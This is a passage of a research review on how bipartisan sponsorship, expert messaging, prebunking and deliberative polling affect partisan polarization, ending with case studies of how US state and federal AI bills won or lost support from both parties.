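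The sponsor's party made a much larger difference in a follow-up with 2,463 of the American participants, which ran from October 30 to November 15, 2020, before and after the presidential election. Participants rated policies for sharing COVID-19 vaccines with other countries. Democrats' ratings averaged 1.13 when Joe Biden and other Democrats proposed the policy, and −0.15 when Donald Trump and other Republicans did. Republicans' ratings averaged 1.36 for their own side's policy and −0.05 for the Democrats'. Among all participants, policies proposed by bipartisan coalitions or experts averaged 0.96, compared with 0.49 for those proposed by one party. Bipartisan sponsorship probably lost some enthusiasm in this study, since both parties' supporters rated their own leaders' policies above 0.96, but it avoided slight opposition from the other party's supporters.

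One explanation is that people's support for a plan depends on how they feel about its sponsor. In the seven-country survey, people rated experts at 1.15 on a combined measure of trust, liking and warmth, their own side's politicians at 0.65, and the other side's at −1.76. The warmer they felt toward a sponsor, the more they supported its plan. The researchers asked about these feelings before presenting the plan, which may have reminded people of their hostility.

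Alexandra Flores, one of the lead researchers, concluded that crisis communicators should rely on scientific sources and "keep prominent politicians out of the spotlight," University of Colorado Boulder reported. Earlier in the pandemic, Bhanot and a co-author had tested support for a policy with different backers. Support did not fall when public health experts backed the policy, but it fell in both parties when government officials did. Anthony Fauci's early vaccine endorsement likewise did not clearly divide the parties.

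Experts can be politically divided too, however. Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, found that ideology predicted critical care physicians' beliefs about COVID-19 treatments, as it did the public's. Physicians' and laypeople's beliefs varied with their preference for partisan cable news but not with their exposure to scientific research. A party that dislikes expert advice can therefore probably find a qualified doctor who rejects it. Confidence in medical scientists had already diverged between the parties by spring 2020.

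### Warning people before the science is disputed

Expert sponsorship loses its value if people come to see the science as political. Bolsen and Druckman tested whether a warning could prevent this. They define politicization as emphasizing the uncertainty that all science contains in order to make people doubt that scientists agree. A politician, a lobbyist or a neighbor can do this without saying anything false.

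The researchers ran the same experiment on two energy technologies, with 2,484 Americans in total. One was fracking, which extracts oil and gas by injecting water, sand and chemicals into rock. The other was carbon nanotubes, tiny graphite tubes that convert sunlight into electricity.

One group read nothing about the technology. The others read about a favorable scientific study, which for nanotubes found that factories could produce them safely on a large scale. Most of these groups also read that politics influences nearly all scientific work, making it unclear what to believe. Before this message, some people read a warning that scientists agreed on the technology's environmental benefits and that nobody should politicize the subject. Others read nearly the same words after the message, as a correction. The table shows the share of each group that supported the technology.

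| What people read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 22% |
| The study | 95% | 94% |
| The study and the doubts | 4% | 17% |
| A warning, then the study and the doubts | 95% | 95% |
| The study and the doubts, then a correction | 20% | 32% |
| The same, after learning they would have to justify their opinion | 85% | 76% |

The warning and the correction used almost the same words, so timing probably explains why their effects differed. People who had already read the warning dismissed the doubts, while people who read the doubts first seem to have judged the correction in light of them. The correction still brought support back to roughly the level among people who had read nothing, or slightly above it. It worked much better on people who expected to explain themselves, as the energy law experiment would suggest.

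Campaigns should expect smaller effects than these. Bolsen and Druckman point out that most participants knew little about either technology and were a captive audience. People without information also tend to choose the middle of the scale, which is counted in the table as not supporting the technology. In the registered report on climate messages, even the most successful message, which included a similar warning, had a far smaller effect. Most Americans had already heard a lot about climate change, so a warning probably works better on a newer issue.

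The warning would also need to be true. The claim that scientists agreed was debatable, as the researchers told participants at the end. When experts do disagree about a risk, communicators can honestly warn only that some people will exaggerate the disagreement.

The study and the warning were also reassuring for both technologies, unlike the evidence on a typical risk issue. Casting doubt on them made people more anxious. Casting doubt on evidence of a danger might make people relax, and a warning might not work as well against a comforting message. The main results also combine both parties' supporters, so they don't establish that a warning would keep the parties from moving apart.

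### Who should speak, and when

The best-supported advice from these experiments is to avoid having only one party sponsor a policy. If only one party is willing, the climate results favor sponsorship by the party whose supporters are more skeptical. Whether this works depends on who speaks for that party, as Democrats' reaction to Trump's early vaccine endorsement showed.

A policy should probably have visible sponsors from both parties from the start. None of these experiments compared a joint launch with a policy that gained its second sponsor later, but corrections work poorly, which suggests that first impressions are hard to reverse. Climate change is a discouraging example. Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman, said that in the 1990s he dismissed it without looking into the science because Al Gore, the Democratic vice president, cared about it. Tim Wirth, a former Democratic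 senator, told Van Boven and colleagues that being interested in climate change came to mean supporting Gore.

Agreement that comes late may also be too brief to help much. *Did COVID-19 change the political communication of polarizing leaders?* describes research in which American leaders' messages about COVID-19 converged briefly from around April 2020, as did voters' behavior. But the party gap in how dangerous people thought the disease was grew that spring.

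There is a good case for letting experts speak before politicians do. In the seven-country experiment, experts did at least as well as coalitions, and they can warn people about attacks on the evidence before those attacks begin. But politicians eventually have to take over because experts can't pass laws, and a coalition then has the advantage over a single party.

### Why leaders may refuse to share the credit

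Flores and colleagues created a coalition by describing one in a survey, but a real coalition needs politicians who think they will benefit from joining it. This is the main objection to relying on joint sponsorship. The experiments show what joint sponsorship could achieve, but not how to get it. Real bipartisan laws don't show how to get it for policies the parties disagree on either, because the parties tend to co-sponsor policies they already agree on.

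Van Boven and colleagues interviewed four former members of Congress, two from each party, about these pressures. Wirth said that members vote according to their constituents' views, whatever they personally believe. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, said that strongly partisan districts choose strongly partisan nominees. Once in office, those members choose the party's leaders, who influence which bills get out of committee.

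When Democrats proposed a climate policy, Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to say they would send an e-mail supporting it. This suggests that a Republican member of Congress thinking of joining the bill would get supportive e-mails mostly from people unlikely to vote for her.

Ordinary partisans may be less of an obstacle than leaders fear. In the seven-country experiment, they supported a coalition's plan about as much as their own side's. But leaders also want to win the next election, and we can't infer from a survey about lockdowns whether voters would reward them for sharing a success with their opponents. In a close race, a joint achievement may give neither candidate an advantage because it helps both equally.

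Politicians may be reluctant partly because they overestimate opposition, as the public does. Inglis described a talk on climate change he gave to Republican politicians in Utah, where bad air was a local problem. Nobody asked a question, and he thought they were afraid that one loud colleague would attack them. In private, he said, people told him that something had to be done. If politicians do overestimate their colleagues' opposition, accurate information could make joining a coalition seem less risky. It would not help where the opposition is real, or where a few primary voters and donors matter more than everyone else.

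Organizers can also require equal membership from both parties. Van Boven and colleagues describe the Citizens' Climate Lobby, a group that members of Congress join in pairs, one Democrat and one Republican. One Republican joined after its volunteers began a meeting by thanking him for his service in Iraq. The rule prevents either party from dominating the group, but someone still has to persuade members of the less willing party to join.

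A joint appearance is easier when neither side has to give up much. The Utah candidates who filmed an advertisement together promised only to respect the election result, so both could keep campaigning on everything else. Sharing credit for a policy is harder, and probably hardest once voters associate the issue with one party. As late as 2008, the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, was promising climate legislation. Two years later, Inglis lost his seat. Sponsors have the best chance of getting both parties' names on a bill before voters associate the issue with one party, as with some early state laws on AI.

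## Deliberation between Republicans and Democrats on climate and energy

People rely less on party cues when they expect to explain their opinions, but voters rarely have to. Deliberative polling puts a random sample of voters in that position. Organizers survey the sample, have its members study an issue and discuss it with people who disagree, and then survey them again. James Fishkin of Stanford University pioneered the method, and by 2021 his center had directed more than 110 of these polls, according to the Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Climate and Energy* (2021).

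The aim of deliberation is to learn what the whole public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. If Republicans and Democrats move closer together after deliberating, some of their disagreement probably came from never having heard the other side's case.

### How a deliberative poll works

*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and results of America in One Room: Climate and Energy, an online deliberation held in September 2021. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited participants from a panel of households it had selected at random. In August, before the deliberation, participants answered 72 questions about climate and energy, mostly by rating proposals from 0 to 10.

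Participants then received a briefing book of arguments for and against each proposal, which experts with differing views had checked for balance. On nuclear power, for example, it said that some people consider it clean and safer than fossil fuels, but also that the United States has no workable way to store the waste. The book presented human-caused warming as the view of 97% of climate scientists, without giving the opposing view equal weight.

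Next, participants met by video in 104 groups of about ten. Software ran the discussions instead of the usual human moderators. It gave each speaker 45 seconds, prompted people who hadn't spoken and stepped in when someone was uncivil. Group members voted on whether they had covered the arguments for and against a proposal before moving to the next one. Each group chose two questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another.

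The discussions covered energy sources, regulations and incentives, other countries' emissions, and how to carry out a national plan. Afterward, 962 participants answered the original questions again in a confidential survey. A control group of 671 people took both surveys without deliberating.

The researchers drew the two groups separately rather than randomly dividing one pool of participants. The discussion group had agreed to spend hours discussing climate policy, while the control group had only agreed to answer questions. Comparing how much each group changed removes the effect of any difference in their starting opinions, but people who volunteer for a long discussion may be more willing to change their minds.

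### Where the parties moved closer

Fishkin and his colleague Larry Diamond report in the Persuasion article *Is the Climate Crisis Just Too Hot for Us to Handle?* that before deliberating, 35% of Republicans and 92% of Democrats agreed that human emissions are causing rising temperatures. Afterward, 54% of Republicans and 94% of Democrats agreed, so the party gap shrank from 57 points to 40. The gap on whether to take "serious action" to reduce greenhouse gases shrank from 50 points to 38. Republican support for eliminating emissions from coal, ideally by 2035, more than doubled from 24%.

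The table shows support after deliberation, as reported by Ono (2021), in *Deliberative Approach to Energy and Climate Challenges*.

| Statement or proposal | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human emissions are causing rising temperatures | 54% | 94% | 40 points |
| Take serious action to reduce greenhouse gases | 57% | 95% | 38 points |
| Eliminate emissions from coal, ideally by 2035 | 53% | 88% | 35 points |
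| Reach net zero emissions by 2050 | 39% | 85% | 46 points |
| End sales of new gas and diesel cars by 2035 | 23% | 71% | 48 points |
| Allow only electricity in new buildings and major appliances by 2035 | 32% | 76% | 44 points |

Fishkin and Diamond describe the remaining disagreements as mostly about timing. The gaps between the parties in the first three rows are only somewhat smaller than in the last three, but the first three look like agreement because a majority of Republicans ended up in favor. Still, the parties converged in a better way than under most of the treatments in earlier sections, because support rose in both parties and rose more among Republicans.

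Democrats had less room to move, so some convergence was likely once opinion shifted toward climate action. But the control group barely changed. Fishkin and colleagues focused on 27 questions on which at least 15% of each party had started at opposite extremes. On 22 of them, participants' answers changed significantly compared with the control group's.

After deliberating, participants supported some green proposals less. Their average support for relying only on renewable energy fell from 6.2 to 5.8, and for declaring a national emergency from 4.9 to 4.5. Support for national goals that let states and companies decide how to meet them rose from 5.6 to 6.9, compared with a rise from 5.7 to 6.2 in the control group.

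Democrats also became more supportive of new nuclear plants, which would be a rare shift toward a position more popular with Republicans, but the evidence that deliberation caused the change is weak. Across all participants, support for adding nuclear power to renewables rose by about 0.3 points, compared with 0.2 points in the control group, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What changed people's minds

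Fishkin and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought more carefully because they believed their views would matter, as well as because they had to give reasons. Their average score on knowledge questions also rose from 62% to 78%. Participants who became more worried about the climate, or more convinced that it is changing dangerously, tended to move furthest toward supporting action.

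These results don't show how much the discussions themselves contributed. No group read the briefing book and heard the experts without also talking to other participants, so the information could have caused most of the change in opinion. In the 27-country experiment, a single fact about scientific agreement had almost no effect on support for action, but a long briefing followed by hours of questions gives people much more information.

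### A year later

The researchers surveyed both groups again in October 2022, just before the midterm elections. They combined the answers to the 27 divisive questions into a score from 0 (most favorable to climate action) to 10 (least favorable). The averages below are for the 845 participants and 574 control group members who completed all three surveys.

| | Participants | Control group | Difference |
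|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 3.74 | 3.97 | 0.23 |
| September 2021 | 3.30 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| October 2022 | 3.75 | 4.29 | 0.54 |

By the following year, participants' views had returned to where they started, while the control group had become less favorable to climate action. If participants would otherwise have changed as the control group did, deliberation still had an effect of 0.31 points, about two-thirds of the original 0.45. The effect faded much more slowly than in the Strengthening Democracy megastudy, where brief treatments lost most of their effect on animosity within two weeks. But a politician who looked only at the participants would see no lasting change. These averages also combine the parties, so they don't show whether the party gap stayed narrower.

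Deliberation also seems to have affected how people connected climate change to their vote. Participants who considered climate more important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, while in the control group the two views were barely related. The same analysis for crime, which nobody had discussed, found no difference between the groups.

Fishkin and colleagues welcome this as evidence that deliberation helps people vote according to their policy views. But it also means that climate opinion better predicted which party people preferred, which is a drawback for anyone trying to keep a risk from becoming partisan. The finding is tentative because the researchers couldn't randomly assign who cared about the climate.

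### Ten minutes with an opponent

De Jong (2024), in *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, tested a conversation between opponents without a briefing book, experts or a moderator, which is much easier to organize. He paired Labour and Conservative voters for an anonymous ten-minute text chat about immigration or redistribution, and 582 people completed the experiment. Partners could see each other's party and opinion throughout. The treatment group answered the survey questions just after the chat. The control group answered them just before, when they didn't yet know that the chat would be about politics.

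The chat raised sympathy for the other party's voters by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale, and willingness to discuss politics with them by the same amount. It had no detectable effect on opinions about the issue.

The increase in sympathy was about 0.3 points smaller for each step between the partners' positions on a five-step scale, though this pattern was only just statistically significant. De Jong also read the chats. In about half, the partners expressed only agreement, and in another quarter they disagreed but looked for common ground. In the remaining quarter they expressed only opposing views, and those people became no more sympathetic to the other side. So part of the benefit probably came from discovering that an opponent was more agreeable than expected.

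Two to three weeks later, the effect on sympathy was no longer detectable, but people were still about half a point more willing to talk politics with the other side. That might make a longer discussion easier to arrange.

### Conversation and structured deliberation

Unlike the chat, which improved feelings but not agreement, the climate event increased agreement but did not improve participants' views of people who strongly disagree with them. Its survey included five questions about such people. On four of them, including whether these people have good reasons for their views, participants changed no more than the control group did. On the fifth, participants became slightly more inclined than the control group to say that these people believe things that aren't true.

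*America in One Room* (2021) reports that Diamond has said the event reduced affective polarization, but these answers offer little support for that. The questions weren't about the other party as such, so they could have missed warmer feelings between partisans. The results were more encouraging at an earlier America in One Room event, which brought 526 voters to Dallas in 2019. The share who thought people with different opinions had good reasons for them rose by 20 points. Several days together in person may increase mutual respect more than video calls do.

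Deliberation changes opinions more than chatting does, probably because it gives people something new to reason about. Two voters who know little about carbon pricing can have a friendly talk without learning anything about it. In a deliberative poll, they read arguments that neither would have thought of and can ask an expert whether the other side's claim is true.

The rules also limit social pressure. When de Jong told people that their partner would see their opinion, Conservatives gave more moderate answers before the chat began, perhaps to avoid an argument. A deliberative poll collects final opinions privately, and its groups don't have to reach a joint verdict. That may be why they seem to avoid the common problem of like-minded groups becoming more extreme through discussion. In the climate event, groups with less varied members changed their views about as much as the others.

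The two experiments differ in country, issue and length as well as structure, so comparing them can't reveal which feature of deliberation matters most.

### Who attends and who pays

NORC invited 24,519 people to take the first climate survey, and 7,980 completed it. Of those, 962 attended the event and completed the final survey, or about 4% of the people invited. Some of the other 96% may have been willing to attend but not needed. The organizers weighted the results to match the population in age, education, race and other characteristics, and matched the participants' party affiliations to the control group's. But weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as curiosity about opposing views. Republicans who thought a Stanford climate event was a trick probably didn't attend, and other Republicans may see them as more representative than those who did.

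Each participant received the equivalent of $300, plus some meals. That comes to nearly $290,000 for the 962 people in the final results, not counting the cost of recruiting them, preparing materials and running the event. De Jong paid each person about €3 for the chat and the surveys around it. Software can make deliberation cheaper by replacing paid moderators, but people still need a reason to give up their time. Paying $300 to 1% of American adults would cost almost $800 million.

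Conversations that cost less to run can reach more people, but may not engage them for long. The platform that de Jong used was open to the public before the 2021 Dutch election and received more than 300,000 visits in five weeks. Visitors spent an average of three minutes there, and some never found a conversation partner.

### People who weren't in the room

Most citizens will never attend a deliberative poll, and may not care what the participants concluded. Fishkin and colleagues cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that if participants change their minds, many other citizens will disagree with the outcome and won't feel that it represents them. Politicians face the same problem. A Republican senator can learn that 53% of Republicans favored eliminating coal emissions after they deliberated, but the voters in her next primary won't have deliberated.

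Publicizing the results might help. Senators Lindsey Graham and Jeanne Shaheen discussed the climate event at a webinar, according to Stanford FSI's *Together For Our Planet* (2021). But Fishkin and colleagues expect that on very polarized issues, hearing about other people's deliberation will often have little effect. The control group's support for climate action declined over the following year, so there is no sign that the publicity changed opinion more widely.

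Governments that give deliberation a formal role don't need to persuade everyone. Mongolia requires a national deliberative poll before it amends its constitution, and its parliament has made amendments based on the results. Fishkin would go further and have very large numbers of citizens use the same software to deliberate before elections. Micah Weinberg, whose organization was a partner in the climate event, is more cautious. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026), he argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

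### Deliberative polls about AI

The method has been used for AI policy. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated about the proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The organizers compared the participants with control groups.

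It is unclear whether this or any other deliberative poll on AI has compared how Republicans' and Democrats' views changed. Any comparison from the 2025 event would be imprecise. If the national sample included 80 supporters of each party, the margin of error on the gap between them would be about 15 points, nearly as much as the gap narrowed on whether humans are causing climate change.

The climate results may also be a poor guide to AI. Fishkin and colleagues expect deliberation to bring the parties together mainly on issues where they start far apart, and on AI they often don't. Large majorities of both parties in competitive states and districts favor a federal agency to regulate AI, according to Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). It would be more useful to test whether people who have deliberated about AI are slower to follow their party if the two parties' leaders later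 take opposing sides. Organizers could do this by staying in touch with their participants and control groups and surveying them again if that happens.

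## How early state AI laws won support from both parties

Some state legislators had to vote on AI before their parties had settled positions on it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) examined why some state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022 won votes from both parties while others split legislatures along party lines. They surveyed legislators, then studied the hearings, speeches and votes behind individual laws. This research can describe how agreement formed but, unlike the experiments on joint sponsorship, can't establish what caused it.

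### What legislators thought about AI

In December 2021 the researchers e-mailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

Across the sample, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would be easy to address, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose major concern. They disagreed more about the remedy, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation.

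They also disagreed about some uses of AI but not others. The table shows the share who thought the risks of each use outweighed its benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Predicting crime for the police | 51% | 18% |
| Automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
| Recommending products, news and posts | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

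Legislators seem to have applied their existing views of the police and the military to AI. Neither party had a long-held position on product recommendations or self-driving cars.

The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so chance alone could produce a difference between the parties of up to about 17 points. The disagreements over weapons and policing are much larger than that. The apparent agreement elsewhere is less certain, because a sample this small could easily miss a 10-point gap. Legislators who answer an e-mail about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

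### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson and colleagues argue that four choices, which they call partisan triggers, can set off a partisan fight over a new issue: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which area of policy the bill falls into. They looked for these triggers in five of the six laws from this period that created new rules for AI, leaving out an Alabama law on facial recognition because they couldn't get enough of its records.

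| Law | What it did | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 118 (2019) | Opened software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois HB 2557 (2019) | Required notice and consent when AI reviews video job interviews | Support from both parties |
| Colorado SB 21-169 (2021) | Required insurers to test their use of AI for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
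| Illinois HB 53 (2021) | Required some employers that use AI in hiring to report applicants' race and ethnicity | A small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado SB 22-113 (2022) | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Republicans divided |

The Idaho law shows how much the definition of the problem can matter. Courts use pretrial risk assessment software to help decide which defendants to release before trial. The bill's Republican sponsor, Chaney, originally wanted proof that the software was free of bias, and supporters warned that it could allow racial discrimination. Another representative denied that the systems considered race. A spokesman for defense attorneys said the bail system was the real injustice and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem."

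The supporters then changed their argument. They said that, whatever anyone thought about bias, companies were using trade secrets to hide how the software weighed each fact about a defendant. The bill barely got out of committee. Chaney agreed to drop the requirement about bias, so nobody had to show the software was fair, and the legislature passed the rest unanimously.

In Illinois, the choice of policy tool seemed to affect support. The 2019 law only required employers to tell applicants about the AI and get their consent. Its Democratic sponsor presented notice as something nobody could object to, a Republican agreed that it was a good "personal protection bill," and two Chamber of Commerce representatives registered their support. Under the 2021 amendment, employers that relied entirely on AI to choose whom to interview in person had to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees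 and hires. It included no fee or penalty, and one Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water," but other legislators considered even this an unacceptable burden on small businesses.

However, the amendment changed both the policy tool and the subject, which went from privacy to racial bias. Since the new duty was so light, the subject may have divided the parties as much as the tool did, and two votes aren't enough to separate their effects.

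Colorado's two laws drew different witnesses. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the 2021 insurance bill or asked for drastic changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The next year, six academics supported the bill limiting facial recognition. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a young facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. The police chiefs' association favored a pause on new purchases. Some of the loudest opponents of the insurance bill supported the facial recognition bill, although it was much stricter than the Illinois rules.

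The survey offers some support for the idea that witnesses matter. When legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI's ethical and social effects, academics came second on average in both parties. The parties disagreed most about private companies, which Republicans consistently ranked a standard deviation higher than Democrats did.

Some companies support regulation, though. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, helped write the Idaho bill. Its members lose business when software recommends releasing defendants without bail, so they had a reason to want limits on it. The bill let Idaho Republicans regulate the software industry while pleasing bail insurers.

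### Choosing the policy area

Political scientists call the lawmakers, lobbyists and familiar arguments around a subject such as insurance or policing a "policy subsystem." A bill taken up in a subsystem tends to get drawn into its existing disputes. Because AI could belong to many subsystems, sponsors could look for one where the parties weren't already opposed, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping."

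Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept it from becoming another fight about crime. In Idaho, a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Medicaid decisions that the state had based partly on algorithms. The testimony interested legislators who had opposed Idaho's bill, because it broadened the issue to how government uses software on citizens in general. Chaney held up a cell phone and warned that people were growing used to constitutional violations "shrouded in technology."

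Winning support from both parties became harder as legislators moved from vague worries to specific harms. The "black box" was a new problem, whereas the parties had long disagreed about racial discrimination. Sponsors also began asking for more than notice, and AI companies got better at lobbying. In 2022, Clearview had almost no allies in Colorado. By 2026, a technology trade group opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing in Connecticut and then asked the governor to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The governor signed it anyway. AI bills are also much less of a novelty now. The same group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, compared with about 150 from 2019 to 2022.

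Some of the early agreement may also have been shallow. Democrats could support a notice requirement as a first step, and Republicans as the most they would accept. Jacobson and colleagues call this a "pseudo-consensus," which lasts until somebody proposes the next step. One Democrat in Illinois warned that notice alone might give employers cover to use AI without addressing discrimination.

Colorado passed a broad, strict AI Act in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter version based on notice, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new version removed important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

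### The bills that didn't pass

Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they couldn't tell whether partisan fights killed other bills, or whether some sponsors avoided every trigger and still failed to pass their bills. Their method would miss a recent bill in Utah, for example. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew the bill in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

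One party also controlled the legislature in each of the three states, so sponsors rarely needed votes from the other party. It is easier to persuade the minority party to support a bill that can pass without its votes than one that needs them.

The framework is also so flexible that a researcher who already knows how a vote went can nearly always find one of the four triggers to explain it. Later events are a somewhat better test because the case studies did not draw on them.

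### The 99 to 1 vote

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the Senate version, states that regulated AI would instead have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said $42 billion in broadband funding was at stake.

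Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, had championed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a compromise with him that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some state laws. After the deal collapsed, she joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the moratorium (Inside Privacy, *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). The amendment passed 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican, voting against it.

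Opposition outside the Senate was just as broad. The moratorium's opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to Cantwell's statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that Republican senators who broke with their party cited deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Blackburn said states were the ones protecting children and content creators online, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

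The senators agreed that states should keep the power to regulate AI, but did not address how any state should use it. A senator who wanted strict rules on hiring algorithms and one who wanted rules only for child safety could both vote to delete the paragraph limiting that power.

The vote to remove the moratorium fits the four triggers well. The problem was federal interference, the tool imposed no new rules, Republican officials were among the most prominent opponents, and the debate was largely about states' rights. But the margin exaggerates the agreement, because Cruz voted to remove his own proposal and other senators presumably also switched once it was clear the moratorium would fail.

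The coalition has held in the sense that Congress still hasn't passed a law overriding state AI rules. But by November 2025, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband money to states whose laws were "onerous."

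### The FRONTIER Act

Agreeing on what a federal law should contain is harder than agreeing to delete one. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that covered everything from AI research funding to teacher training. As a single bill, it might have gone to eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they split it up so that each part went to the committee responsible for its subject. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July. The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has supporters from both parties.

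The FRONTIER Act would apply only to companies that train the largest AI models. These companies would have to publish information about their models, plan for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

The bill's sponsors mostly left out rules on how businesses and governments use AI. States could keep their own rules on those uses, along with general civil rights and consumer protection laws, so Congress could avoid the arguments about discrimination that had divided Illinois and Colorado. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

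The bill's sponsors had to address states' power over AI developers. The July version would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan published an outline on November 19 that would let stricter state laws survive. She also wanted to expand incident reporting and to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

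The partnership came under serious strain within a few months. It began to weaken when one partner's party gained power, although Democrats still have good reason to seek Republican votes. They will hold 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

### Bills about children and hacking

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has found Democratic partners by connecting AI to harms that both parties already want to prevent. His GUARD Act would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. Eight Democrats and four other Republicans had signed on by April 2026, when Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) called the act the current AI bill most likely to become law.

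In October 2026 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill on hacking by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). It would extend an anti-hacking law to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers who knew or should have known that an agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability if they had no reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

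Hawley had already argued for liability at a hearing on September 30, where he called AI agents "a product" whose makers should pay for the harm they cause. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. That let him avoid contradicting Trump, his party's leader, who had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax in a post two weeks earlier (cited in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Treating AI agents as faulty products is a clear example of subsystem shopping, because a senator can support the bill without deciding whether the president is right.

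These bills cast doubt on the idea that Republicans will accept only light rules, because banning a product for minors and threatening executives with prison are among the strictest forms of regulation. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also want a federal program to evaluate advanced AI systems. In the 2021 survey, 38% of Republican legislators already favored formal regulation, so there may be enough of them to form coalitions with Democrats even if most of their party disagrees.

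But AI bills attract sponsors more easily than votes. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, warned in September against smothering innovation, and the House left for a six-week recess. By mid-October, Congress had not passed an AI law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. That month, three Democratic senators introduced an AI risk bill without a Republican partner, as PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports.

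### Governors on both sides

Two Democratic governors, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah, lead a council on AI at the National Governors Association. On November 22, 2026, the association published principles under which the federal government would oversee national and international risks, while states would keep authority to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

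Governors of both parties have an interest in defending state power, so they can agree on this more easily than on racial bias or the size of government. It's too early to know whether their agreement will last. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) reports that they haven't committed to a particular bill and said only that they would judge any attempt to override state laws by the association's existing principles on federalism. A rewritten FRONTIER Act would force each governor to decide whether its limits on state power were acceptable.

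## Public opinion and message tests on AI risk

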